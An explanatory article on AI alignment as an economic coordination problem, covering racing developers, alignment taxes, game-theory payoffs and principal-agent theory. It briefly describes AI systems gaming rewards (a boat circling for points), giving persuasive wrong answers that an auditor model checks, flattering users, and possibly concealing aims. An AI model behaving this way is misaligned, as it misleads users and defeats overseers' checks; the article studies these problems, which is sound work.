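# AI Alignment as an Economic Coordination Problem: The Argument, Market Failure and the Critics

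## What do alignment, market failure and coordination problem mean?

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. Computer scientists have mostly treated it as a technical problem. Some economists and AI researchers also offer an economic explanation of how alignment could fail, which they compare to pollution. Factories pollute a river because people downstream bear most of the damage and a factory that pays to clean up loses business to one that does not. On this view, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in a similar position because they bear only part of the harm they risk, gain by being first, and cannot bind their rivals. Writers often summarize this by calling alignment a coordination problem. The explanation draws on computer science, welfare economics and game theory, and writers define several of its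 terms differently.

### Aligned with whom?

Suppose a social network trains a program to choose which posts each user sees, and scores it by engagement, meaning how much users click, comment and stay. The program becomes very good at raising engagement, partly by showing people posts that make them angry at the other political side. The manager who ordered it wanted a lively site, and is dismayed to find that users have grown more polarised. The program scores well but doesn't do what he wanted, because the score ignored polarisation, which he cared about.

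The example follows one in *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a paper for a handbook on AI governance. Korinek and Balwit use it to illustrate a failure of direct alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that creates and runs it. Direct alignment takes three steps. The operator has to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions. The manager failed at the first step. The second step fails if a phone's owner says "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning his brother Jonathan, and the phone assistant rings his boss. For the third, Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who wants a résumé-screening program free of racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the program still infers race from names, addresses and schools.

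Korinek and Balwit also consider a version of the social network story in which the manager learns about the polarisation and carries on. The software and its effects are the same, but the system now does what its operator wants. This is a failure of social alignment, which requires a system to serve the interests of everyone it affects. Used alone, the word "alignment" refers to direct alignment, which requires a system to pursue the goals its developer or operator intends. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and Korinek and Balwit read this as direct alignment. Others use the word more loosely. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, lists six different problems that people call "the alignment problem", from preventing a takeover by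 AI agents to making systems reliable at the tasks users set them.

An argument can be right about one kind of alignment and wrong about the other, as the two versions of the manager show. If a government fines the company for polarising its users, the indifferent manager has a reason to change course. The dismayed manager already had a reason, but he had not put what he wanted into the score, and he would not learn how from a fine. A better technique for specifying goals would help him, but the indifferent manager would only use it to make the same program more effective.

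The two kinds of alignment are connected, though. Korinek and Balwit point out that rules for operators affect AI systems only if the operators comply and the systems then do what the operators want, so a policy aimed at social alignment depends on direct alignment. Money also affects direct alignment. A developer may fail to control its own system because nobody knows how to, or because it released the system before running checks it could have run. These two failures may look the same from outside, and much of the dispute between the economic and technical camps is about which to expect.

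Social alignment is also difficult because people disagree about what they want. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, in general, no method short of dictatorship combines everyone's rankings of the options into a complete and rational ranking for society. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees. This standard leaves many questions open, but it covers the gravest one, human extinction, which they say almost everyone agrees should be avoided.

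### Market failure and the alignment tax

A market failure is a situation in which self-interested choices in a market leave people worse off than they could jointly be. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, starts from the standard result that buyers who can see how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the maker a reason to invest in safety. But if a restaurant's diners cannot see the kitchen, thorough cleaning costs money and brings in no extra customers until somebody falls ill, so the kitchen is likely to be less clean than the diners would have been willing to pay for.

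Hidden information is one cause of market failure. Another is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide on the activity. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. A driver who knows about the fault will demand a lower price for the car. But a pedestrian whom the car might hit has no part in the sale, so neither buyer nor seller has a market reason to consider the risk to her. Externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits people who never paid for it. Harmful externalities should be taken into account, but they don't always need to be removed. Korinek and Balwit note that society accepts the losses one company inflicts on another by making a better product, and that a harmful side effect may be worth tolerating if the benefits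 are large enough.

Public goods are a special case. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) gives national defence and the control of infectious disease as examples. Once a town has got rid of a disease, even residents who refused to contribute are safer. Each resident can therefore hope to free-ride on the rest, and if enough of them do, the town spends too little. Published knowledge about how to make AI safe is also a public good.

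The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of capability that a developer accepts to make a system aligned. Similarly, a speed limiter makes a delivery van safer but its deliveries slower. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to Christiano.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, divides the tax into lost performance, development cost and delay. If an aligned model has to attempt every task twice to match an unaligned one, it needs twice the computing power, which is a performance tax of 100 percent. Development cost includes researchers' time and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. For InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the essay's rough guess is that this cost was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing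 GPT-3. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took OpenAI about nine months, but by the time of the essay the same process took about three, because the team could reuse data and code. These figures are old and come from one company, but they show that the size of the tax depends on the method and can fall quickly.

The alignment tax can even be negative. The same essay reports that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls this an "alignment subsidy". LessWrong's *alignment tax* uses "max tax" for the opposite extreme, in which aligning a system would eliminate all of its performance. According to EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax: getting developers to pay it, through persuasion or collective arrangements,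 and reducing it through research. Economists have more to offer on the first, and engineers on the second.

### Careful or fast: two games

Whether developers accept the alignment tax may depend on what they expect each other to do, and game theory is the usual tool for analyzing such choices. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, either to be careful and accept the tax or to be fast and skip it. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

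The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both developers are careful, they share a safe market and get 3 each. If both are fast, they share the same market at greater risk and get 2 each. If only one is fast, it takes most of the market, which it values at 4 even after allowing for the danger. The careful developer loses business, still faces the risk, and gets 1.

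If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by being fast either way, and so does B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both being careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition for this result: the payoff for defecting alone (the temptation) is higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation (the reward), which is higher than the payoff for mutual defection (the punishment), which is higher than the payoff for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff).

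The second table shows an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It is the same as the first except that the payoffs for mutual care and for being the only one to go fast are swapped.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Perhaps the developers have come to fear an accident with their own systems more than they value the extra market. A now does best by being careful if B is careful, but still does best by being fast if B is fast. Both being careful and both being fast are stable outcomes, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Both developers prefer the careful outcome, but either will choose to be fast if it doubts that the other will be careful.

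Only this second game is a coordination problem in the strict sense, meaning a problem of reaching the better of several stable outcomes. The simplest cases involve almost no conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) mentions driving on the right and, from David Hume, two men in a rowing boat who get nowhere unless they pull in time. In both cases, nobody gains by leaving the pattern once the others follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by leaving the good outcome, so that outcome is not stable and the game is not a coordination problem in this sense.

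Some writers on AI distinguish the two games. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. They reserve "coordination game" for cases where both states want a mutual pause but each fears pausing alone, and they place the prisoner's dilemma among the cases where a race is the only stable outcome. de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise separates coordination problems, such as agreeing on common AI platforms, from competitive races. Others use "coordination" for both games. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as "the canonical coordination failure". *Institutional AI* (2026) uses "coordination problem" for games in which each player would gain by departing from the outcome that is best for the group, a feature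 that the strict sense rules out. A better term for the loose sense is "collective action problem", which can cover both tables. Askell and colleagues use it for situations in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each, given what it expects of the others, sees an advantage in defecting.

The difference matters because the two games respond to different remedies. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will be careful. Askell and colleagues give the general rule: A should be careful if

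p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is A's payoff when both are careful, b when A alone is careful, c when A alone is fast, and d when both are fast. With the numbers of the assurance game, careful is worth 3p + 1 and fast is worth p + 2, so A should be careful whenever it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma careful is worth 2p + 1 and fast 2p + 2. Fast is ahead by exactly one point whatever p is, and A would go fast even if it were certain that B would be careful.

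Trust and information can therefore solve the assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race between states to superintelligence is a game of this kind, distinguishes verification from commitment. Inspections show each side what the other is doing without changing the payoffs, and in this game that can be enough. They need not be perfect, because the more valuable mutual restraint is, the less confidence each side needs that the other will hold back. If mutual care in the second table were worth 10 instead of 4, A would need only a one-in-eight chance that B will be careful. All of this depends on each side preferring restraint when the other holds back, so the argument will not persuade readers who think winning the race would be worth more than mutual restraint.

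In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator fines any developer that goes fast 2 points. Going fast alone then yields 2 instead of 4, and going fast together yields nothing, so each developer does better to be careful whatever its rival does. This requires an authority that can detect the offence and collect the fine. A government can do this with companies on its own territory, but nobody can do it with two great powers, and *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that no realistic commitment between states could outweigh stakes as high as survival.

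Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can look more like a stag hunt, because players can threaten to retaliate and promise to reciprocate. Developers release many models over many years, so a company that cuts corners today may find that its rivals do the same tomorrow. These incentives are weaker if one release could decide the race or cause a catastrophe, since there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

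Which table fits AI development depends largely on how developers weigh winning against disaster, and formal models of races exist partly to work that out. Mistaking one game for the other does harm in either direction. Askell and colleagues observe that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Developers who mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt may exchange sincere-sounding promises and then all go fast. A developer that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that restraint is hopeless will go fast, and rivals who see this will have good reason to do the same.

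## What does the economic argument claim?

Both tables use invented payoffs. The economic argument gives reasons to think that real developers face payoffs of much the same kind. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Making an AI system safe costs money or time.
2. A developer bears only part of the harm that it risks.
3. Arriving first pays.
4. No developer can bind its rivals to be careful.
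5. Developers therefore supply less safety than all of them would choose together.

### What evidence would count against it?

A careful developer pays for testing, better data and research into a system's effects on society. Askell and colleagues add the revenue it loses by refusing to build a product, such as a facial recognition system that would threaten civil liberties. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, counts the computing power that safety work uses, since a chip running a safety experiment cannot train a stronger model or serve a customer at the same time. The premise would be false if the methods that make the most capable systems safe also paid for themselves. InstructGPT is a small piece of evidence that they could, because people preferred its answers. But the kind of work that would have to pay for itself is months of testing for a rare and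 catastrophic fault, which customers do not notice in the way they notice whether a model follows instructions.

The developer's share of the harm is harder to measure. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They blame a "stark market failure", in which labs collect the rewards while the public bears the gravest risks. The ratio alone doesn't show a market failure, since a bakery may spend far more on flour than on fire safety and still spend enough on fire safety. The limits of the law are better evidence. Askell and colleagues point out that some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for, that diffuse harms such as a loss of trust in online sources are hard to trace to one company, and that future generations cannot sue.

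A developer that counts only its own losses underestimates the harm from a catastrophe, even one that would kill everyone, including its own staff. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out every lab's stake, and with three equal labs, each counts a third of the industry's loss and none of the public's. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a similar gap among investors in AI: each considers the size of a shared loss but treats its probability as fixed, although their combined investments can raise it. The premise would fail if developers had to pay for the risk in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance with premiums that rose with each system's danger and payouts large enough to cover the damage.

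Askell and colleagues say they are unsure whether being first is an advantage. A leader can keep its methods secret, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and get to scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. But a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes with customers and wait until the regulations are clear, and some business research finds that latecomers often do better. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. Figures showing that developers a few months behind earn about as much as the leaders would be strong evidence against that assumption. Even if the race has no end, developers competing to stay ahead still have a reason to hurry, at least while the gap between them is small.

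Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use game theory to study when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm watches the other's progress and can change its own speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without a contract. At levels in between, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable, as in the assurance game.

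So developers may not need to bind each other if they fear disaster enough and can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts the premise on more practical grounds. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she asks what stops a handful of people racing to build AI from coordinating, when they themselves call it a huge and imminent risk. The clearest refutation would be a case of competing developers slowing down together, without a law requiring it, for long enough to lose something by it.

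In the conclusion, "all of them" means the developers, not the public. Askell and colleagues compare a price war with pollution. Shops in a price war have a collective action problem because they would all like higher prices, but their customers benefit. A race to cut safety differs from a price war if it leaves both the public and the companies worse off. If the companies were content with the result, the public would still suffer an externality, but the companies would have no common interest in fixing it. The argument therefore works only if developers would prefer a safer race. Even then, their joint preference may fall short of what the public would want. Gan's benchmark for coordination adds up the labs' own stakes and leaves out everyone else's losses.

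Some theoretical work suggests that competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on one supplier's AI model, and finds that competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. These companies are customers of a frontier developer, so the result doesn't show that competing frontier developers would behave the same way. It also doesn't show that the spending would be enough for the public.

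### From Askell and colleagues to the economists of 2026

The argument took much of its present form in 2019, when Askell and colleagues asked why some other industries avoid a race to the bottom. Drug companies, for example, also gain by reaching the market early. The group thought the most plausible explanation was that customers, courts and regulators have made it expensive for companies to sell unsafe drugs, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept.

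These pressures are weaker for AI. Developers may not know how dangerous their own systems are, and regulators know less. A company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. If progress came in sudden leaps, one company might get years ahead of the rest, and then dissatisfied customers and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to restrain it.

Askell and colleagues took the mechanism of the race from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. When one company moves money from safety to speed, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, so the rivals do the same. The companies end up in roughly the same places as before, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme case, even the winner barely gains from winning.

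The most useful part of the paper is a set of five conditions that make cooperation more likely. They come from the rule for when a developer should be careful. For the assurance game, rearranging that rule gives the least trust a developer needs, meaning the lowest probability of a careful rival at which care is worthwhile:

p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The letters a to d stand for the same payoffs as before, and the payoffs in the second table again give a p* of one half. The names of the conditions below come from Askell and colleagues, and the numbers are illustrative.

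| Condition | What it means | Example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Rivals seem likely to be careful | p rises | 1/2, as before |
| Shared upside | Being careful together is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | b rises from 1 to 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Being fast alone gains less | c falls from 3 to 2 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Being fast together is worse | d falls from 2 to 1.5 | 1/3 |

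If b rose by a full point, to 2, the trust needed would fall to zero, because a developer would lose nothing by being careful alone. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to resolve. With the payoffs in the first table, the value of being careful together would have to rise from 3 to more than 4 before trust made any difference. Even at 5, a developer would need to think there was at least a 50% chance that its rival would be careful.

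The conditions match familiar features of the industry. A close race makes it more tempting to cut corners, because a small gain in speed may decide who wins. Fines and liability reduce what a careless developer can gain, whether or not its rivals are careless too. Customers who pay more for safe products reward care even when only one company provides it. Askell and colleagues also mention OpenAI's 2018 promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Such a promise is meant to make losing the race less damaging. Trust and distrust can also reinforce themselves, since a company that visibly distrusts its rivals gives them a reason to distrust it.

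Industries sometimes create these conditions for themselves. In the United States, chemical companies set up a scheme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Researchers generally regard the nuclear scheme as more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. If so, the example only partly supports the case for voluntary cooperation.

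Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis has limits. They treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, though companies can invest more or less in safety. A company might also cut corners without realising it, or disagree with its rivals about whether it has kept a promise. The analysis mostly assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues think this assumption is false and use it as a worst case, but they warn that treating companies this way could help make it true.

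Fudenberg and Koh list the 2019 paper among studies of AI competition that contain no formal model. Several economists produced formal models in 2026. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

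Gan separates two of the premises that Askell and colleagues combined. The first is the "contest", in which labs compete for a prize that goes mainly to whoever arrives first. The second is the "hazard externality", the danger that a lab's speed adds for others. Gan can therefore remove one from the model and see how much of the race remains.

The argument also appears in official assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls harm to third parties a typical market failure and says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

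### A necessary part, the main bottleneck or the whole problem?

People who accept the premises still disagree about how much follows from them. The most modest conclusion is that coordination is one necessary part of the solution, since a safety technique protects nobody if developers will not pay to use it. Askell and colleagues claim only this much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that the risk depends "not only on technical considerations" but also on market structure and institutions. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger made a similar case, arguing that safety is expensive and preventing extinction benefits everyone, so no single developer has enough incentive to pay for it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the technical side, arguing that systems that are aligned individually can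 still do harm as a group, so technical work should complement political and institutional measures. Someone who thinks the technical problem is much harder than the coordination problem could agree with all of this.

A stronger conclusion is that coordination is the main obstacle, so solving it would reduce the danger more than a better technique would. The Harris School comes close to this view, saying the answer may depend "as much on economics as on technology". Andrew Critch, a technical researcher, goes further and prioritizes the interactions among many AI systems and institutions over aligning any single system.

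One comparison in Gan's model seems to support this claim, though Gan does not state it explicitly. When three labs race at full speed and each devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule made every lab devote 25 percent to safety but left them free to race, the probability would fall only to 53.6 percent. If the labs instead adopted the research speed that was best for them jointly, it would fall to 4.1 percent.

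The starting figure of 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. The more serious problem is that the model assumes safety research will make progress. In the model, slowing down helps because it gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, and a year of their work cuts the later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If their work taught them nothing, slowing down would increase the danger in the same equations, because risky systems would be in use for longer. The comparison therefore shows what coordination could achieve only on the assumption that researchers can solve the technical problem given time.

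The strongest conclusion is that alignment is itself a coordination problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, comes nearest to it. LaCroix, a philosopher, treats AI alignment as one of a wider class of coordination problems between agents with different goals and different information, and describes it as primarily socio-political. In this account, misalignment can arise because the system's objective fails to capture what people want, because people can't see what the system is doing, or because the people it affects want different things. LaCroix also says that this account complements technical work, and elsewhere writes more cautiously that alignment is a matter of governance "rather than engineering alone".

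The economic premises do not support the strongest conclusion. A single developer with no rivals, who would bear every loss its system caused, would gain nothing by hurrying and have nobody to restrain. It could still make the dismayed manager's mistake of leaving polarisation out of the score. LaCroix would count that as a badly specified objective, but the developer has no other party to coordinate with. This is a coordination problem only if the term also covers the relation between a designer and a machine.

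### The AI system as an employee

Economists do have a theory that fits that relation. A principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ and whose work is hard to observe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to AI a year before Gillian Hadfield wrote with Askell and Brundage about cooperation. Their version concerns one designer trying to get one machine to do the right thing, with no competing companies involved.

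An ideal contract would specify what the agent earns for every action in every situation, but no real contract does. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 may not cover hurricanes or rotten peas. The people who write contracts cannot think of everything, find it expensive to write down what they do think of, and cannot always verify what happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each difficulty in the design of reward functions, the rules that score a learning system's behaviour. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the boat circled to hit targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them as contract writers do.

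Some of the economists' advice applies well to AI. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect what the tests miss, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer may need to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that a much less reliable reward for considerate driving has some effect.

In the paper's best example, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and since the reward doesn't cover vases, the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract didn't cover vases either would walk round it, because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that aligned AI will need to draw on outside norms in the same way. Today's language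 models can describe such norms fluently, which solves part of the problem, but they may still not act on them.

The theory and the argument about developers share the central idea that rewards leave out something other people value. A developer's revenue doesn't reflect harm to strangers, just as the robot's reward doesn't account for the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw this connection themselves, describing a perfect market as a way of aligning private decisions with social welfare and an imperfect one as a failure of alignment.

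The analogy breaks down because employees and AI systems get their motives differently. An employee arrives already wanting money, free time and respect, and her contract changes only what she gains by acting on those wants. An AI system has no wants before training, and training produces whatever goals it ends up with. In principle this makes the designer's task easier than the employer's, because a system with the right goals would need no bonus. LaCroix makes the same point by saying that the artificial agent has no inherent values.

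In practice it can make the task harder. An employer can rely on a bonus because people want money. A training reward is a signal that changes the system, not a wage it receives and spends, and the resulting goals may not match the reward. If they don't, the designer may not know what the system is pursuing, let alone what to offer it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that once a system's goals differ from people's, there is a real conflict of interest and contract theory applies again. That may help people manage a misaligned system, but it doesn't explain how to train an aligned one.

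Standard economic results need checking even when they are used to manage such a system. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute. Economists have shown that an employer who does not know everything an agent could do should pay the agent a fixed share of the output. But the proof assumes that none of the agent's possible actions could severely harm the employer.

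*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of motives by defining "incentive" more narrowly. Training gives a model an incentive to do something if it makes the model more likely to do it. The paper starts from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. On this view, a society can reduce crime by changing those quantities, without first making people more virtuous.

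In their version, one model (the solver) answers questions and another (the auditor) decides whether to check the answers. Let q be the probability of a check. The solver does better to be honest if

q × g > t,

where g is the difference between its reward for passing a check and its reward for failing one, and t is the temptation to give a persuasive wrong answer. Let h be the probability that the solver is honest. The auditor does better to check if

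(1 − h) × R > h × f + k,

where R is its reward for catching a bad answer, f its penalty for a false alarm and k the cost of checking.

Suppose that t is 1, g is 4, R is 10, f is 2 and k is 1. The two sides balance when the auditor checks a quarter of the answers and the solver is honest three quarters of the time. If the designer doubles g to 8 by punishing the solver more harshly, the auditor needs to check only an eighth of the answers, but the solver is no more honest at the new balance. The harsher penalty makes cheating rarer at first, which makes checking less worthwhile, so the auditor checks less and cheating returns to its earlier rate. The designer can make the solver more honest at the balance point only by changing the auditor's rewards. Training does not reliably settle at such a point, so Agarwal and colleagues use a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards.

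They tested the method on programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. It reduced hallucinations, meaning wrong programs the solver submitted when it could have declined to answer, by up to 52 percent compared with the best alternatives. On a separate set of problems, it reduced them by 32 percent compared with a fixed reward. When trained without an auditor, the solver declined almost every problem. These are good results, but the setting is favourable because anyone can run a program to see whether it works. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a very capable system is concealing its aims.

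Like the argument about developers, this approach looks for rules under which self-interested players behave well, but here one designer sets all the rewards and so has no rivals to persuade. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies the idea within a single system, which it proposes to build from modules for which aligned behaviour is the easiest option. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies' safety policies, which it treats as public commitments about what evaluation results a model needs before release. A developer still has to decide whether to pay for any of this. Training two models costs more than training one, and a company in a hurry may skip the auditor to save time.

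### Growth and capitalism

Other writers think that focusing on developers is too narrow and that the problem lies in the wider economy. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy whose goal is endless growth is misaligned with human wellbeing and the environment, so AI that companies develop within it is unlikely to be aligned with either. They agree that competition and profit work against safety, and describe the large technology companies as being in an arms race. Someone who compares unsafe AI to pollution would usually keep the market and make developers pay for the harm, for example through taxes. O'Neill and colleagues would use such taxes but would also change the economy's goal.

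Their alternative to maximising is "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards without pushing any single goal to the extreme. They would cap the energy that data centres use or the computing power available for AI, and favour tools that people control rather than agents that act on their own. They would also turn the leading labs into non-profits, or move AI development into a national or international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

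The paper claims that the pursuit of profit and market share speeds up the race, and that AI built in a growing economy would itself pursue growth. The first claim is plausible and fits the premise that developers benefit from arriving first. The second is less clear, because companies mostly train language models to give answers that people rate highly and to complete tasks correctly, and neither is the same as raising GDP. A company that wants to grow could build a modest, well-controlled tool, and a charity could build a dangerous system by mistake. Developers under not-for-profit ownership might also still race for prestige or national advantage.

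In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders distinguish two sorts of cause. They class AI systems' mixing up facts or falling for stupid tricks as technological problems. They treat who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether it takes publishers' revenue as questions about incentives under capitalism. They quote the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said in 2021 that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism".

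Schneier and Sanders's main example is an AI assistant for doctors. It could give a doctor more time to listen to each patient, or the practice's managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The software would be the same in both cases. They point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data, public computers and renewable power, to show that other incentives are possible.

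Flattery is harder to classify as a technical or commercial problem. Schneier and Sanders call it technological, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please people by telling them what they want to hear. The cause is commercial if developers know how to reduce flattery but keep it because users enjoy it, and technical if they have tried to remove it and failed, though both could be true of the same model.

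Schneier and Sanders share the premise that developers do not bear the full cost of what they do, and they want companies to pay for their energy use and environmental damage. But they say the goal should not be to slow AI down, which is the remedy Gan's model implies. They disagree with Gan largely because they have different harms in mind. Taxes and stronger antitrust enforcement could spread the gains from AI more fairly at any speed of development. But speed matters a great deal if the danger is that developers lose control of a system before anyone has learned how to make it safe.

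## Which market failures affect spending on alignment?

How much a developer underspends on safety depends on how fast spending reduces the danger and on whose losses the developer counts. An invented example, with numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, shows how these two factors interact.

### An externality that the developer shares

Suppose a developer can spend s billion dollars on making a powerful new system safe. The probability of a catastrophe is then

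P(s) = 0.10 × e^(−s/2).

With no spending on alignment, the probability of a catastrophe is 10 percent, and each $1.4 billion spent halves it. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion, which is everything it owns. It would cost society as a whole, including the developer, $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year.

The developer wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its expected loss:

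s + 100 × 0.10 × e^(−s/2) = s + 10e^(−s/2).

This total is lowest where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by one dollar. That happens when 5e^(−s/2) = 1, so s = 2 ln 5, or about 3.2. The developer therefore spends about $3.2 billion, which leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Society would minimise s + 1,000e^(−s/2), which gives 500e^(−s/2) = 1 and s = 2 ln 500, or about 12.4. Spending about $12.4 billion would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 0.02 percent.

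Spending the missing $9.2 billion would cut society's expected loss from $200 billion to $2 billion, so the danger that remains without it is a hundred times what society would choose. The developer is hardly reckless. It removes four fifths of the original danger out of self-interest alone, and an outsider would see a large and sincere safety programme.

The same steps work for any loss of L billion dollars, where L is greater than 20. Whoever takes that loss into account spends 2 ln(L/20) billion dollars, which leaves a 2/L probability that the loss occurs.

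| Losses that count | Size ($ billion) | Spending ($ billion) | Probability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's assets | 100 | 3.2 | 2% |
| Its assets and the lives of its staff | 150 | 4.0 | 1.3% |
| Everyone's losses | 10,000 | 12.4 | 0.02% |
| Everyone's, with an allowance for future people | 100,000 | 17.0 | 0.002% |

The row about staff shows a difference from pollution. A factory owner can live upstream, but a developer's own people would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, so the harm is not wholly external. Yet even if the catastrophe killed all 5,000 of a developer's staff, and the developer valued each life at $10 million, counting those deaths would add only $50 billion to the loss it considers and $0.8 billion to its spending. In this respect, carbon dioxide is a closer comparison than river pollution, because the owners of a coal plant live in the same climate as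 everyone else and still burn coal.

The calculation may understate how much the people in charge care about the risk, since they may fear their own deaths more than any financial loss. A chief executive who thinks this way has a personal reason to want limits on the whole industry, which the owner of a polluting factory rarely has. But limits on AI risk are harder to set than limits on pollution. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions and charge for each tonne, whereas a 2 percent risk of catastrophe produces nothing to measure unless the catastrophe happens.

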